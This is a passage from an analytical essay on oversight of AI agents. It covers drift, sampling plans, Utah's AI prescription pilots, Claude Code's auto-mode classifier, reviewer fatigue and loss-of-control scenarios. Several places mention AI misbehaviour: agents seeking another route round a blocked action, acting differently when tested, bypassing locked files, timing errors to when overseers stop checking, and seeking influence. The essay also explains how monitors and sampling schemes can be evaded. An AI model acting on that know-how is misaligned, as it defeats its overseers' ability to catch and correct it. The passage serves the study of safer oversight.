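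A chart tuned for a 6% error rate is much worse at detecting smaller changes. Below an error rate of about 3.7%, the score falls on average, so an alarm requires a chance cluster of errors. If the rate rose from 2% to 3%, a chart with a threshold of 3 would take about 415 audits, or more than a year, to raise an alarm. *Many Steps into One* (2026), which uses these charts to decide when an agent should stop reusing saved reasoning, cites earlier work showing that a badly tuned chart can take longer to detect a change than it usually takes to raise a false alarm.

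A chart also does not make up for having too few cases. In simulations by Hubig and colleagues, most hospitals with only seven relevant patients a year got no alarm within the year even when their results had worsened. The wholesaler would have the same problem with changed bank details, which come up only a few times a year. It would do better to check every change than to wait for a statistical signal.

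### Comparing the agent with what someone approved

The wholesaler can find some changes without statistics. When it approves the agent, it can save a copy of the agent's permissions, standing instructions and memory, and record its model version. Every month, software can list what has changed since then for a manager to read.

This would work well for the late fees, because the note "Regular customers: waive late fees" would appear in the list as a new sentence, and a manager could reject it before the restaurant chain paid late. It would work less well for the split invoices. The log doesn't state that the €5,000 limit applies to each invoice, so the manager would see only nine pairs of new entries that all looked routine. Comparing the agent's decisions with and without its log is a better way to find a precedent that nobody has put into words.

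Permissions need a similar comparison between the approved list and what the agent can do. Chan and colleagues recommend that AI companies keep lists of the actions their systems may take and the human review each one requires. They warn that practice may differ from the list, because managers may grant exceptions easily or approve requests without much thought. At Amazon, a list of Kiro's own permissions might have looked sensible, since the trouble came from the engineer's role Kiro was using. The firm should therefore also search the agent's activity log for actions that the approved list does not cover.

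### What hides a change

All these methods depend on someone recognising an error, so none of them will reveal a mistaken rule that the auditors have come to share. A second auditor from the same office may agree with the first, and planted errors won't include anything that the person planting them considers correct.

An outsider is more likely to notice the drift. The firm could give someone from another company the invoices, the orders and the original written limit, ask them what should happen, and only then show them what the agent did. This person would also question some good local habits, so the firm would have to accept more false alarms.

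A firm can miss gradual drift if it keeps updating the baseline it compares an agent with. Suppose the agent's error rate rises from 2% to 6% over a year in twelve equal steps, and the wholesaler compares each month with the one before. The wholesaler would need about 11,500 audits to detect the first step, from 2% to 2.33%, but it makes only about 290 payments a month. It could miss every step, even though the error rate tripled over the year. Comparing each month with the original 2% would reveal the rise much sooner.

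But an original baseline can also become unsuitable, as *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes of agents that learn or whose inputs change. If the wholesaler starts importing ovens, the customs paperwork will make the agent's work look abnormal against last year's baseline. The firm can add a newer baseline for the imports but keep the original, because replacing the original every month would hide slow drift.

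The same problem affects automated monitors. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes cumulative-sum alarms that learn what normal work looks like from successful runs alone. If the wholesaler collected its "successful" runs in week twelve, they would include split invoices, and the monitor would treat the next one as normal.

Checks that aren't random leave gaps even when the checkers are excellent. Pistillo and colleagues report that automated monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and that people review about 50 of those. These reviewers learn nothing about the activity that the monitors failed to flag. If they read a few unflagged records chosen at random, they would have some chance of finding what the monitors missed. Some models also behave differently when they suspect a test, so a good result on a recognisable test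 is weaker evidence of how they behave in ordinary work.

### Drift or legitimate adaptation

A change that sets off an alarm may be an improvement. The wholesaler's agent might learn to read a supplier's new invoice format, or start querying bills it used to pay. A test that counts every difference from week one as a fault would penalise both.

In 2022, Brecker and colleagues interviewed 26 experts, including engineers, auditors and researchers, about assessing AI systems that change. The experts had no reliable way to tell desired changes from undesired ones. Even specialists struggled to predict how new training data would affect a system, and the available tools detected deviations only after they had occurred. Some organisations avoided retraining their systems for fear of making them worse. That prevents drift caused by retraining, but it would not have helped Instacart, because the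 change was in its customers.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* defines drift as divergence from an explicit reference, such as a goal, plan or policy. By that definition, the wholesaler can't yet say whether its agent has drifted. Its only references are the word "routine" and a limit that doesn't mention split purchases. Someone with authority has to decide what the limit is for before the firm can classify the change.

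The manager should therefore judge the rule and not just the latest invoice. Under that rule, the agent may pay for a purchase of any size without a signature, as long as the supplier splits the bill into small enough parts, even though any one pair of €4,000 payments for an oven looks harmless. The lack of trouble from the nine earlier pairs should not count in the rule's favour.

If the manager rejects the rule, the firm has to correct the agent's instructions, remove or relabel the precedents in its log, and review the nine purchases. If the manager approves it, perhaps for two trusted suppliers and up to €10,000, it becomes a policy with a named approver and a date. The firm should still keep the original baseline so that next year's manager can see how much the agent's behaviour has changed since week one as well as since the last approval.

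## Arrangements for reducing human checks on purpose

Once a manager has decided which payments the wholesaler's agent may make, the firm still has to decide how many of them the clerk should check. So far, the clerk has checked a smaller share whenever work got busy. The firm could instead decide in advance how well the agent must perform before the clerk checks fewer payments, and what would make the clerk go back to checking all of them.

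### Dodge's sampling plan

Factories have had a rule of this kind since 1943, when Harold Dodge of Bell Telephone Laboratories published a continuous sampling plan. The plan is meant to keep the share of faulty items leaving the production line low, according to Hryniewicz's *Acceptance sampling of discrete continuous processes*. An inspector examines every item until *i* in a row are good, then examines only a fraction *f* of the items that follow. If the inspector finds a faulty item, they go back to examining every item.

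Suppose the wholesaler sets *i* at 50 and *f* at one in ten, and the clerk picks the sample at random. If the agent gets a share *p* of payments wrong and the clerk catches every error in the payments checked, then in the long run the clerk checks this share of payments:

*f / (f + (1 − f) × (1 − p)ⁱ)*

The term (1 − *p*)ⁱ is the chance that 50 payments in a row are correct. It is 36% at an error rate of 2% but under 5% at 6%, so an agent that makes more errors takes much longer to qualify for lighter checking.

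| Agent's error rate | Share of payments checked | Errors missed per 100 payments | Errors missed if the clerk always checks one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 11% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2% | 23% | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 4% | 46% | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| 6% | 71% | 1.7 | 5.4 |
| 10% | 96% | 0.4 | 9.0 |

When the clerk checks a fixed sample, tripling the agent's error rate triples the number of missed errors. Under Dodge's plan, the clerk checks more payments as errors become more common, so a rise from 2% to 6% barely changes the number missed. As long as the agent's error rate is steady, missed errors average no more than about 2.2 per 100 payments, however high that rate is. Quality engineers call this ceiling the average outgoing quality limit.

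Dodge's plan also reacts quickly. If the error rate rises to 6% while the clerk is checking one payment in ten, the clerk will find an error after about 17 checks, or two and a half weeks. The cumulative-sum chart with a threshold of 3 took about 14 weeks to detect the same rise. But because the plan treats every error as an alarm, the clerk will return to full checking about every nine weeks even if the agent's error rate stays at 2%. Each time, the clerk will have to check 87 payments on average to get 50 correct ones in a row.

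### What the plan takes for granted

The upper limit on missed errors depends on statistical control. Derman, Johns and Lieberman, in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, define this as a constant chance that each item is defective, independent of the other items. The wholesaler's agent meets neither condition. A vendor update can suddenly change its error rate, and one bad precedent in its log can lead to nine bad payments.

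Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still limits missed errors without this assumption, though with the wholesaler's settings the limit is much higher. Suppose the agent makes no mistakes while the clerk checks everything, then gets every payment wrong once the clerk starts sampling. On average, nine wrong payments will go out before the clerk catches one. The clerk then goes back to checking everything, fifty correct payments follow, and the cycle repeats. Nine payments in every sixty, or 15%, go out wrong.

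Errors are unlikely to fall into that pattern by chance. They might if an agent could predict when its overseer would stop looking, a possibility Mitchell and colleagues raise. A firm could also produce a milder version by accident if it gave the agent harder work after 50 correct payments. The clerk would then be checking least just when the agent's record no longer predicted its performance.

Dodge's plan also works better when the items being checked are much alike, as they are on a conveyor belt. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes it as a method for conveyor-belt production, in which an inspector classifies each unit as defective or not. At the wholesaler, a wrong bill for paper towels and a payment to a forged account would each count as one error, and 50 correct towel payments would lead to lighter checking of both kinds of payment.

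The firm could avoid this by keeping a separate count for each kind of payment. If suppliers change their bank details four times a year, the agent would need more than twelve years to get 50 changes right in a row, so the clerk would keep checking every change. The firm could also restart all the counts whenever the vendor updates the model.

Careless checking is harder to fix. If a hurried clerk catches only a third of the errors, a 6% error rate will look like 2%. Under the plan, the clerk will then check 23% of payments instead of 71%, and about 5.5 errors per 100 payments will get through. A clerk who considers split invoices normal will never count them as errors. A firm that uses Dodge's plan therefore still needs planted errors and an occasional outside auditor.

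### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day. After that, physicians review only a sample each week.

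Dodge's plan relaxes checking after an unbroken run of good items, whereas these stages change with the number of patients. ASCO AI in Oncology mentions no error rate that would delay the next stage or bring back an earlier one. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), to which two Nolla companies are parties, includes the company's safety procedures. All parties must sign any amendment to those procedures, so the company would have to consent to any stricter review that the procedures don't already provide for.

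An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, has no automatic return to closer human review. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires physicians to review renewals for 250 patients before the prescriptions reach the pharmacy, renewals for the next 1,000 patients after they do, and then 5–10% of renewals each month. The company has to report how often physicians agree with the AI, but the agreement sets no minimum. The state can demand a plan if the company fails to meet its obligations, and it can end the pilot at any time. Either step depends on an official noticing a problem and deciding to act, while under Dodge's plan a single error triggers the return to closer review.

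A third pilot does set a standard. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 psychiatric renewals by the company Legion's AI, and with more than 99% of the next 1,000, before checking is reduced to monthly samples. An AI that physicians disagreed with 4% of the time would have only about a 3% chance of passing the first test. However, the department gives no minimum agreement rate for the monthly samples, so the standard does not require closer checking if agreement later falls.

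Agreement is also an unreliable measure of safety, because a physician who has stopped reading the AI's recommendations will agree with all of them. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations. This is stronger evidence if they chose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice, since people tend to settle on an answer they have already been shown. Disagreement doesn't always indicate an error, either. If physicians rejected 4% of prescriptions and each rejection counted as a defect, Dodge's plan with the wholesaler's settings would keep them reviewing 46% of prescriptions indefinitely, even though the rejections might only reflect a preference for one cream over another.

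Outside evaluation would help show how good the AI and its reviewers are. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports health law scholar Michelle Mello's concern that nobody planned an independent evaluation of Doctronic's system. Nolla's agreement at least allows the company to share data with state-vetted outside auditors.

The best argument for light checking in the acne pilot may be that the AI can do so little. It chooses only from approved treatments applied to the skin, and it doesn't treat severe acne. It has few vague instructions to interpret, so de facto rules are less likely to form, and a poor choice of treatment is usually easy to reverse.

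### Software that approves actions

Claude Code's auto mode reduces human checks by having software approve actions instead of a person. According to Anthropic's description of the design, the agent can read and search files without any approval. It can also edit files inside the project without approval, because the user can inspect and undo those edits later. Narrow standing permissions, such as permission to run a tool that tidies code, still apply, but auto mode suspends broad ones, such as permission to run anything in Python.

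The classifier reviews everything else, including other commands, requests to websites, changes to files outside the project and attempts to launch more agents. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, control returns to the user. If the agent is running where no user can respond, the software stops it instead.

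An agent is unlikely to reach these limits through scattered mistakes by the classifier. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions before the classifier wrongly blocked twenty of them. If an agent does reach a limit, it is more likely that the agent is repeatedly attempting something dangerous or that the classifier is repeatedly blocking the same harmless step.

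Both limits count only the actions that the classifier blocks, so if the classifier became worse at recognising dangerous actions, control would return to people less often. Dodge's plan similarly returns to full checking less often when the clerk misses errors. Even when control does return to a person, that person may be one of the many users who approve nearly every request.

### Comparing manual and automatic sessions

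In the experiment, paid testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier. Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, some with manual approval and some in auto mode. All of them came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data, and its safety software had flagged each one for review. An AI model graded how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual sessions also did worse at every other level of severity.

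These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report how many sessions its software flagged in each mode, so the percentages don't show which mode led to serious harm more often. Suppose the software flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automatic ones. Then serious harm would have occurred in at least 63 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 72 of every 100,000 automatic ones, and auto mode would look slightly worse. If the software flagged both kinds equally often, auto mode would be much better.

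Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems. People who follow this advice use manual approval for the work most likely to cause serious harm, which would raise the manual figure even if their reviewing were excellent. Many manual users also have standing rules that let commands run without a prompt, so a person may never have seen some of the harmful actions in "manual" sessions. However, auto mode sessions can run longer without interruption, which gives the agent more time to do harm and probably raises the auto mode figure.

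Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. In the same announcement, it tells business customers that auto mode users submit about 25% more pull requests. It would get stronger evidence by assigning auto mode at random and counting harm in all sessions, flagged or not.

The session data and the tester experiment together make it fairly likely that auto mode is safer than clicking "approve" by habit. They don't show that it is safer than reading each request carefully, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it is. Its engineers say the mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

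### Should people approve each action?

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, thinks asking people to approve an agent's actions one by one is a mistake. In an interview reported in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, he predicted that reviewers would start well and then slip to an okay job, and that "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job." He compared them to nurses who answer every alarm on their first day and stop after weeks of false ones.

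Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end". Every agent at Amazon has its own identity, so logs distinguish what an agent did on Eric's behalf from what Eric did himself. Whoever deployed the agent is accountable for the result. Fixed rules forbid destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of permissions, and software narrows those permissions to fit the task. He also reports much better results when an agent is told why an action is forbidden, because an agent told only "no" tends to look for another way to achieve the same end.

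Separate identities address a real weakness. Before the AWS failure, Kiro had inherited an engineer's permissions, which an agent with its own permissions doesn't do. Accountability helps less against slow drift, because someone has to discover the problem before anyone can answer for it. It can also be unfair. Passi and Singh warn in *The Oversight Fallacy* that people who supervise agents may become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for failures they had no practical way to prevent. They want companies to give the job only to people who get the time, training and authority to do it.

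Mitchell and colleagues agree with Brandwine that repeated approval wears people down, but conclude that companies should redesign the work to support human judgement. Reviewers could record their own decision before they see the agent's. They could review a finished piece of work instead of forty separate steps. Software could handle the checks that need no judgement, such as whether two account numbers match. Companies could stop rewarding reviewers for speed and make sure nobody approves work they personally benefit from.

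Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may dislike systems that make them think harder, and that software that measures a reviewer's attention is a form of workplace surveillance that an employer could misuse. They collect these proposals from earlier research and argue for them, but do not report a trial of them all together.

Both sides would limit what an agent can do without approval, but they disagree about how much better people could become at reviewing. Some of the experiments are encouraging, since feedback and planted errors both helped people find more faults. But the improvements were much smaller than the gap between Anthropic's testers and its classifier.

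That contest involved commands that are dangerous almost anywhere. Nobody has written down that the wholesaler's €5,000 limit is supposed to cover a whole purchase, so a general-purpose classifier can't apply that rule. The wholesaler could sensibly have software compare the account number on every payment, which costs almost nothing, and save the clerk's time for phoning suppliers and checking whether the agent's interpretations are ones the firm wants.

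European law gives some support to Mitchell and colleagues. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems by people who can spot anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, and override or reverse what the system does. (An agent that pays a wholesaler's invoices would probably not count as high-risk.) Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules list what overseers must be able to do but don't address whether anyone could do it at every decision. Telling overseers about automation bias does little to prevent it, so a company that wanted to show its overseers were effective would have to measure how many planted errors they catch.

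### Who checks the checker?

Automated approval still requires someone to check the classifier, which is why critics object that it only moves the problem. Reading a sample of the classifier's decisions is a poor way to check it. If an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, and the classifier misses two of the ten, a person who reads a random 1% of the actions has about a 2% chance of seeing at least one of the two it missed.

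However, software is far easier to test than a person. A company can run a classifier on 1,000 planted cases in an afternoon. At the wholesaler's pace, testing the clerk on as many would take more than fifty years. If the classifier missed 7% of them, the company would know its true miss rate on similar cases was between roughly 5.5% and 9%, which is a more precise estimate than any single clerk's record could provide.

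Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode in this way during a two-week project for Anthropic. Anthropic used some of Apollo's synthetic cases to improve the classifier, and Apollo then retested it on others Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the unseen cases the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets of cases, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had deliberately made the cases difficult, so neither figure applies to everyday use. The newly missed cases are a reason to repeat the whole test after every update, even one that improves the average.

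Testing works only when someone knows the right answers, which makes it hard to test the classifier for mistakes about consent. Only the user can say whether "clean up the PR" was meant to cover rewriting the project's history. Test cases can also be wrong. Passi and Singh studied a computational biology laboratory where researchers give agents repeatable tasks and examine the results and logs afterwards, instead of watching the agents continuously. Closer review sometimes revealed that an agent had taken a shortcut, and sometimes that the researchers' reference answer was flawed.

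Automated checking also concentrates risk, because every customer of a classifier shares its blind spots, whereas a blind spot in the wholesaler's clerk harms only one company. Improvements to the classifier likewise reach every customer at once.

The objection doesn't rule out automated checking, but it does identify a job that people still have to do, which is much smaller than approving every action. A manager who reads one test report a month can set aside an hour for it, and people in the flight simulator were very good at watching for failures when they had nothing else to do. Still, the manager may start skimming after a year of good reports. The testers could occasionally include results from a deliberately weakened classifier and see whether the manager notices.

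### Expiring permissions and rotating reviewers

Wang and colleagues found that permissions can outlive the reason for granting them. If an AI agent's permission has an end date, it lapses unless someone renews it, so inattention reduces the agent's latitude instead of increasing it.

Each of Utah's pilots lasts twelve months and continues only if the state decides to extend it. Doctronic can request one extension of up to a year, at least 30 days before its pilot ends. Claude Code's broad standing rules, by contrast, stay in the user's settings when auto mode suspends them, and they take effect again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

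Amazon ties permissions to tasks, so an agent can no longer change a database once it has finished upgrading it. The Next Web reports no results for this arrangement and notes that none of Amazon's safeguards is foolproof. Software that works out permissions from a user's intentions could also misread those intentions, as Anthropic's classifier sometimes does.

A weakness of expiry is that users may approve renewals without thinking. A request to renew permission for all Python commands gives the user very little information. It would be more useful to report that the agent had used the permission 3,000 times in the past month and that only four of those uses involved the script for which the user granted it. A firm could also end permissions after particular events. For example, the wholesaler's agent might lose its authority to pay without approval whenever the vendor updates the model,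 and regain it after passing the forty-invoice test.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that companies rotate reviewers, enforce breaks and divide long or high-stakes jobs into shifts. A reviewer who missed a planted error might take a break or move to other work. They suggest having people alternate between doing a task with AI and without it, which would help preserve the skills needed for checking. They report no trial of rotation among people who supervise AI agents.

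Rotation alone would probably do little to help people catch dangerous commands, because Anthropic's testers missed most of these commands even when fresh, and a break did not restore people's vigilance in the flight simulator.

Rotating reviewers may be more effective against de facto rules, provided the new reviewer comes from somewhere with different habits. Two clerks who share an office and swap desks every month will probably both consider split invoices normal. A clerk borrowed from another branch might miss a forgery the regular clerk would recognise, but would be more likely to ask why one oven needed two invoices.

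## Whether local drift could add up to a large-scale loss of control

If 10,000 firms had a bad rule like the wholesaler's rule on split invoices, and each lost €4,000, the total would be €40 million, which insurers and courts could handle. A large-scale loss of control would be more serious, because people could no longer correct or stop the AI systems that run important parts of society. Some researchers argue that many small reductions in checking, each sensible by itself, could lead to it.

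### Christiano's two scenarios

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes two ways this might happen. The first, which he calls "going out with a whimper," starts from the fact that machine learning works best on goals people can measure quickly. For example, trial and error can make an AI system very good at reducing the number of reported crimes, which is easier to measure than preventing crime. At first the system lowers that number by preventing crime, but eventually it can lower it further by suppressing complaints. People notice early problems like this and improve the measure. As the world grows more complex, though, they also hand the job of fixing such problems to AI systems that pursue measurable goals. Human intentions then have less and less influence on society's direction, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that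 something has gone wrong.

The second scenario adds AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Training favours systems that perform well, and performing well is a good way to gain influence, so training may not remove them. They make themselves useful while people could still recover from their misbehaviour. They have less reason to behave well once society depends too heavily on automation to recover from many systems failing together. Christiano expects the breakdown to come during a war, natural disaster or cyberattack, when a few failures push other systems into unfamiliar conditions where they fail too.

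Both scenarios involve more than reduced verification. In the first, someone could check every result against the measure and find nothing wrong, because the measure is at fault. In the second, some systems have goals that nobody gave them. Christiano wrote in the comments under his post that his median outcome was that people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### Gradual disempowerment

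*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to loss of control that doesn't require AI systems to seek influence. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI systems take over most of that work, institutions lose a reason to serve people, and voting and consumer choice may not make up for the loss. Competition makes this hard to resist, because an organisation with strict human oversight is slower than a rival without it. People who still review decisions also come to need more AI to understand them.

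This argument goes even further beyond verification, because people could check every AI output, find all of it correct, and still lose influence because nobody needed their labour. The part relevant to the wholesaler is the claim that competition gradually weakens oversight. Kulveit and colleagues published a version as a position paper at a machine learning conference, so it is an argument about where current incentives lead, not a measurement of how far anyone has gone in that direction.

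### What the argument about checking needs

An argument from reduced checking alone can leave out measurable goals and the value of human labour, but it needs five premises.

| Premise | Best support so far |
|---|---|
| People check less as systems become more reliable | Measurement, for individuals over hours or months |
| Organisations that use the same few models make the same errors | Measurement in small tests; conjecture for whole industries |
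| Signals of error weaken | Arithmetic for a single firm; conjecture for society |
| People lose the skill or capacity to resume checking | One disputed measurement, and analogy with older automation |
| Dependence makes reversal costly | Analogy with economic and military competition; conjecture about later stages |

The decline in checking has the best support, but it isn't harmful by itself. The harm from errors that people miss is roughly

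*number of actions × error rate × share of errors missed × harm per missed error*

Suppose the wholesaler's agent makes 1,000 payments, gets 2% wrong, and the clerk misses a fifth of the errors. Four bad payments go out. If a better agent gets only 0.2% wrong and the clerk now misses four-fifths of the errors, fewer than two go out, so the firm is safer even though the clerk catches a much smaller share. But if the firm then gives the agent ten times as many payments, 16 bad ones go out. The firm may also let the agent make larger payments. Checking can therefore decline for a long time while results improve, and whether total harm rises depends mostly on how much more work and authority people hand over.

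Even if the total losses from local drift rose, they would still be separate losses. They would lead to a catastrophe only if many errors occurred at the same time or people could not recover from them.

### The same errors everywhere

Shared models could cause many firms to make the same error at once. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of adopting a disastrous rule. If the firms are independent, about ten adopt one each year, and even 30 would be extraordinary. If they all use one model and the rule comes from that model, there is a 1% chance each year that all 1,000 firms fail together, and otherwise none do. Other firms can cover for ten failed suppliers but not for 1,000, so sharing a model is more dangerous even though the average number of failures is the same.

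Some evidence suggests that AI systems share weaknesses. The AI shopkeeper and manager in Anthropic's vending experiment ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. Different models can also fail in the same way. In Lim and Neo's tests, models from three developers all sometimes bypassed a locked file. These tests are small and don't show how often thousands of firms would make the same serious mistake in the same week.

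Much of the drift described so far is also local. The wholesaler's nine precedents are in its own log, and another firm's agent has a different log, different suppliers and perhaps no €5,000 limit. But a vendor's update reaches every customer, and a fraud that works on one model can too. Every copy of a model could also tend to apply spending limits to each invoice, in which case many firms would end up with the same de facto rule without any contact.

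An error shared by a thousand firms is more likely to be noticed than an error at one firm, and the vendor may be able to fix it for all of them at once. This helps only if someone notices the error before it does irreparable damage.

### Whether failures would restore caution

A firm that checks less finds fewer errors even if its agent is getting worse. In Christiano's scenario, the same thing happens to whole societies. He adds that fixing every small failure promptly could also remove warnings, because people may never see a medium-sized failure that would persuade them to make larger changes.

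Visible failures sometimes restore caution. Tesla tightened its warnings after the fatal crash in Florida, and AWS began to require peer review for access to production systems after its outage. But the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study caught about as many silent defects before meeting a visible failure as afterwards. Organisations can write a new rule after an accident, but individuals who become more attentive may lose that attention over time or focus on the wrong things.

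Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios leave out this kind of correction. Jedlička finds that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh both include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that restrains it. The societies in these scenarios slide towards disaster with little opposition. Jedlička points out that people have historically organised, protested and fought over new technologies. They also react to what they believe is happening, as when customers who think a sound bank is failing withdraw their money and ruin it. A backlash against AI could therefore come well before any great disaster.

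This is a good objection to any forecast of a smooth decline, but it is less reassuring about unnoticed drift, because people can't react against a rule they haven't discovered. Christiano also expects popular movements for reform, but thinks they will mostly be badly aimed. A public campaign might well get AI out of schools without affecting its use on the wholesaler's invoices.

### What happened to the colonoscopists

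If people did become alarmed, they would still need to be able to check the work themselves. The best-known evidence that AI can erode this ability comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it only on some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6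 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Workload is a more serious possible confounder. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 when those done with AI are included. Busier doctors may be more tired or have less time for each patient. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute the rise mainly to the suspension of Poland's national screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists.

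That explanation weakens the workload objection somewhat. The study counted diagnostic colonoscopies, and many of the extra ones may have filled appointments that screening patients would otherwise have taken, so the doctors' total work may have grown much less than the figures suggest. But the same explanation means the new patients may simply have had fewer adenomas. Although the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the reason for the examination was unknown in more than a third of cases.

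There are other reasons for caution. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI, which was no better than their rate before AI was introduced. A change in patients or working conditions could have lowered the later rates both with and without AI. The five women among the 19 doctors account for about two-thirds of the shortfall. They had begun with an unusually high rate of 37.5%, and part of their decline may have been a return to normal after a few good months. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

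The closest later test found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
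|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results after the AI was removed differed significantly from those before it was introduced. This isn't an exact replication, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once the AI is gone. Osmani had similarly doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and wondered whether they had only changed their habits. The software also hadn't improved the experienced Norwegians' results, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose skill.

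Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, though ordinary learning over that time could have hidden a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

One result supports the premise but has several competing explanations, and a later result points against it. Neither comes from the situation that matters most to the argument, in which people stop doing the work for years, because all these doctors still performed colonoscopies themselves. For longer absences, writers rely on analogy. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) describes a hypothetical lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years and becomes less able to sense what is missing. Mitchell and colleagues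 cite developers who have become so distant from the code they review that they struggle to fix even simple problems.

A firm can lose the capacity to check its payments without losing the skill. If the wholesaler has more payments than the clerk has time to check, even an excellent clerk can't go back to checking them all. The firm would have to hire and train someone first, perhaps in the middle of an emergency.

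### Letting software do the checking

The decline in human checking would matter less if automated checkers improved faster. They are already much better than people at some jobs, as Anthropic's classifier was at blocking dangerous commands. Carl Shulman made a broader version of this point in a 2019 reply to Christiano. He thought the intermediate stages of Christiano's scenario were unstable, because either people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage, or they would already have lost the power to do so and things would quickly get much worse.

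Christiano's post includes the counterargument that whatever polices highly capable AI systems must understand them better than they understand it, and that once those systems outperform people, the policing must be automated too. The automated checkers then come from the same kind of training and may have the same faults. How much this matters depends on how independent their errors are of those made by the systems they check, which researchers can measure.

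It also depends on the kind of work. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, software will soon be excellent at comparing account numbers but remain weaker at deciding what a manager meant by "routine". De facto rules arise from open-ended questions like that one, so automated checkers could greatly reduce ordinary errors while leaving many of those rules in place.

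### The cost of going back

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared AI systems to 100 billion employees to whom people have delegated their work. He argued that people would by then have no other way to get the work done, and that the system could stop them from taking it back. His 2019 post describes a difficulty that arises earlier, which is that states that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. That argument relies on a familiar analogy with competition between countries and firms, while the AXRP argument is conjecture about systems far more powerful than a payments agent.

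Kapoor and colleagues give a reason to doubt that dependence will grow so fast. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what the technology can do. They see institutions as a source of stability in the meantime. If they are right, laws, professional rules and inertia would keep people involved in checking for years after an AI system could do without them, giving them time to find bad rules.

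There is evidence of such delay in fields where mistakes can kill. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that these fields have adopted AI slowly, largely for safety reasons. Utah's staged acne pilot fits this pattern. In programming, however, many Claude Code users have let it run commands without asking for approval, and no institution stopped them. The argument from delay is therefore stronger for hospitals than for software, although hospitals also depend on software.

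Kapoor and colleagues want some delays shortened, such as those in drug testing, and criticise people who treat existing procedures as fixed. They also say that institutions need serious reform and that resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from failures, is the most neglected defence against AI risks. They are arguing against fatalism more than predicting that all will be well. For the wholesaler, resilience would mean keeping a second way to pay suppliers and someone who knows how to use it.

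### With or without an AI that intends harm

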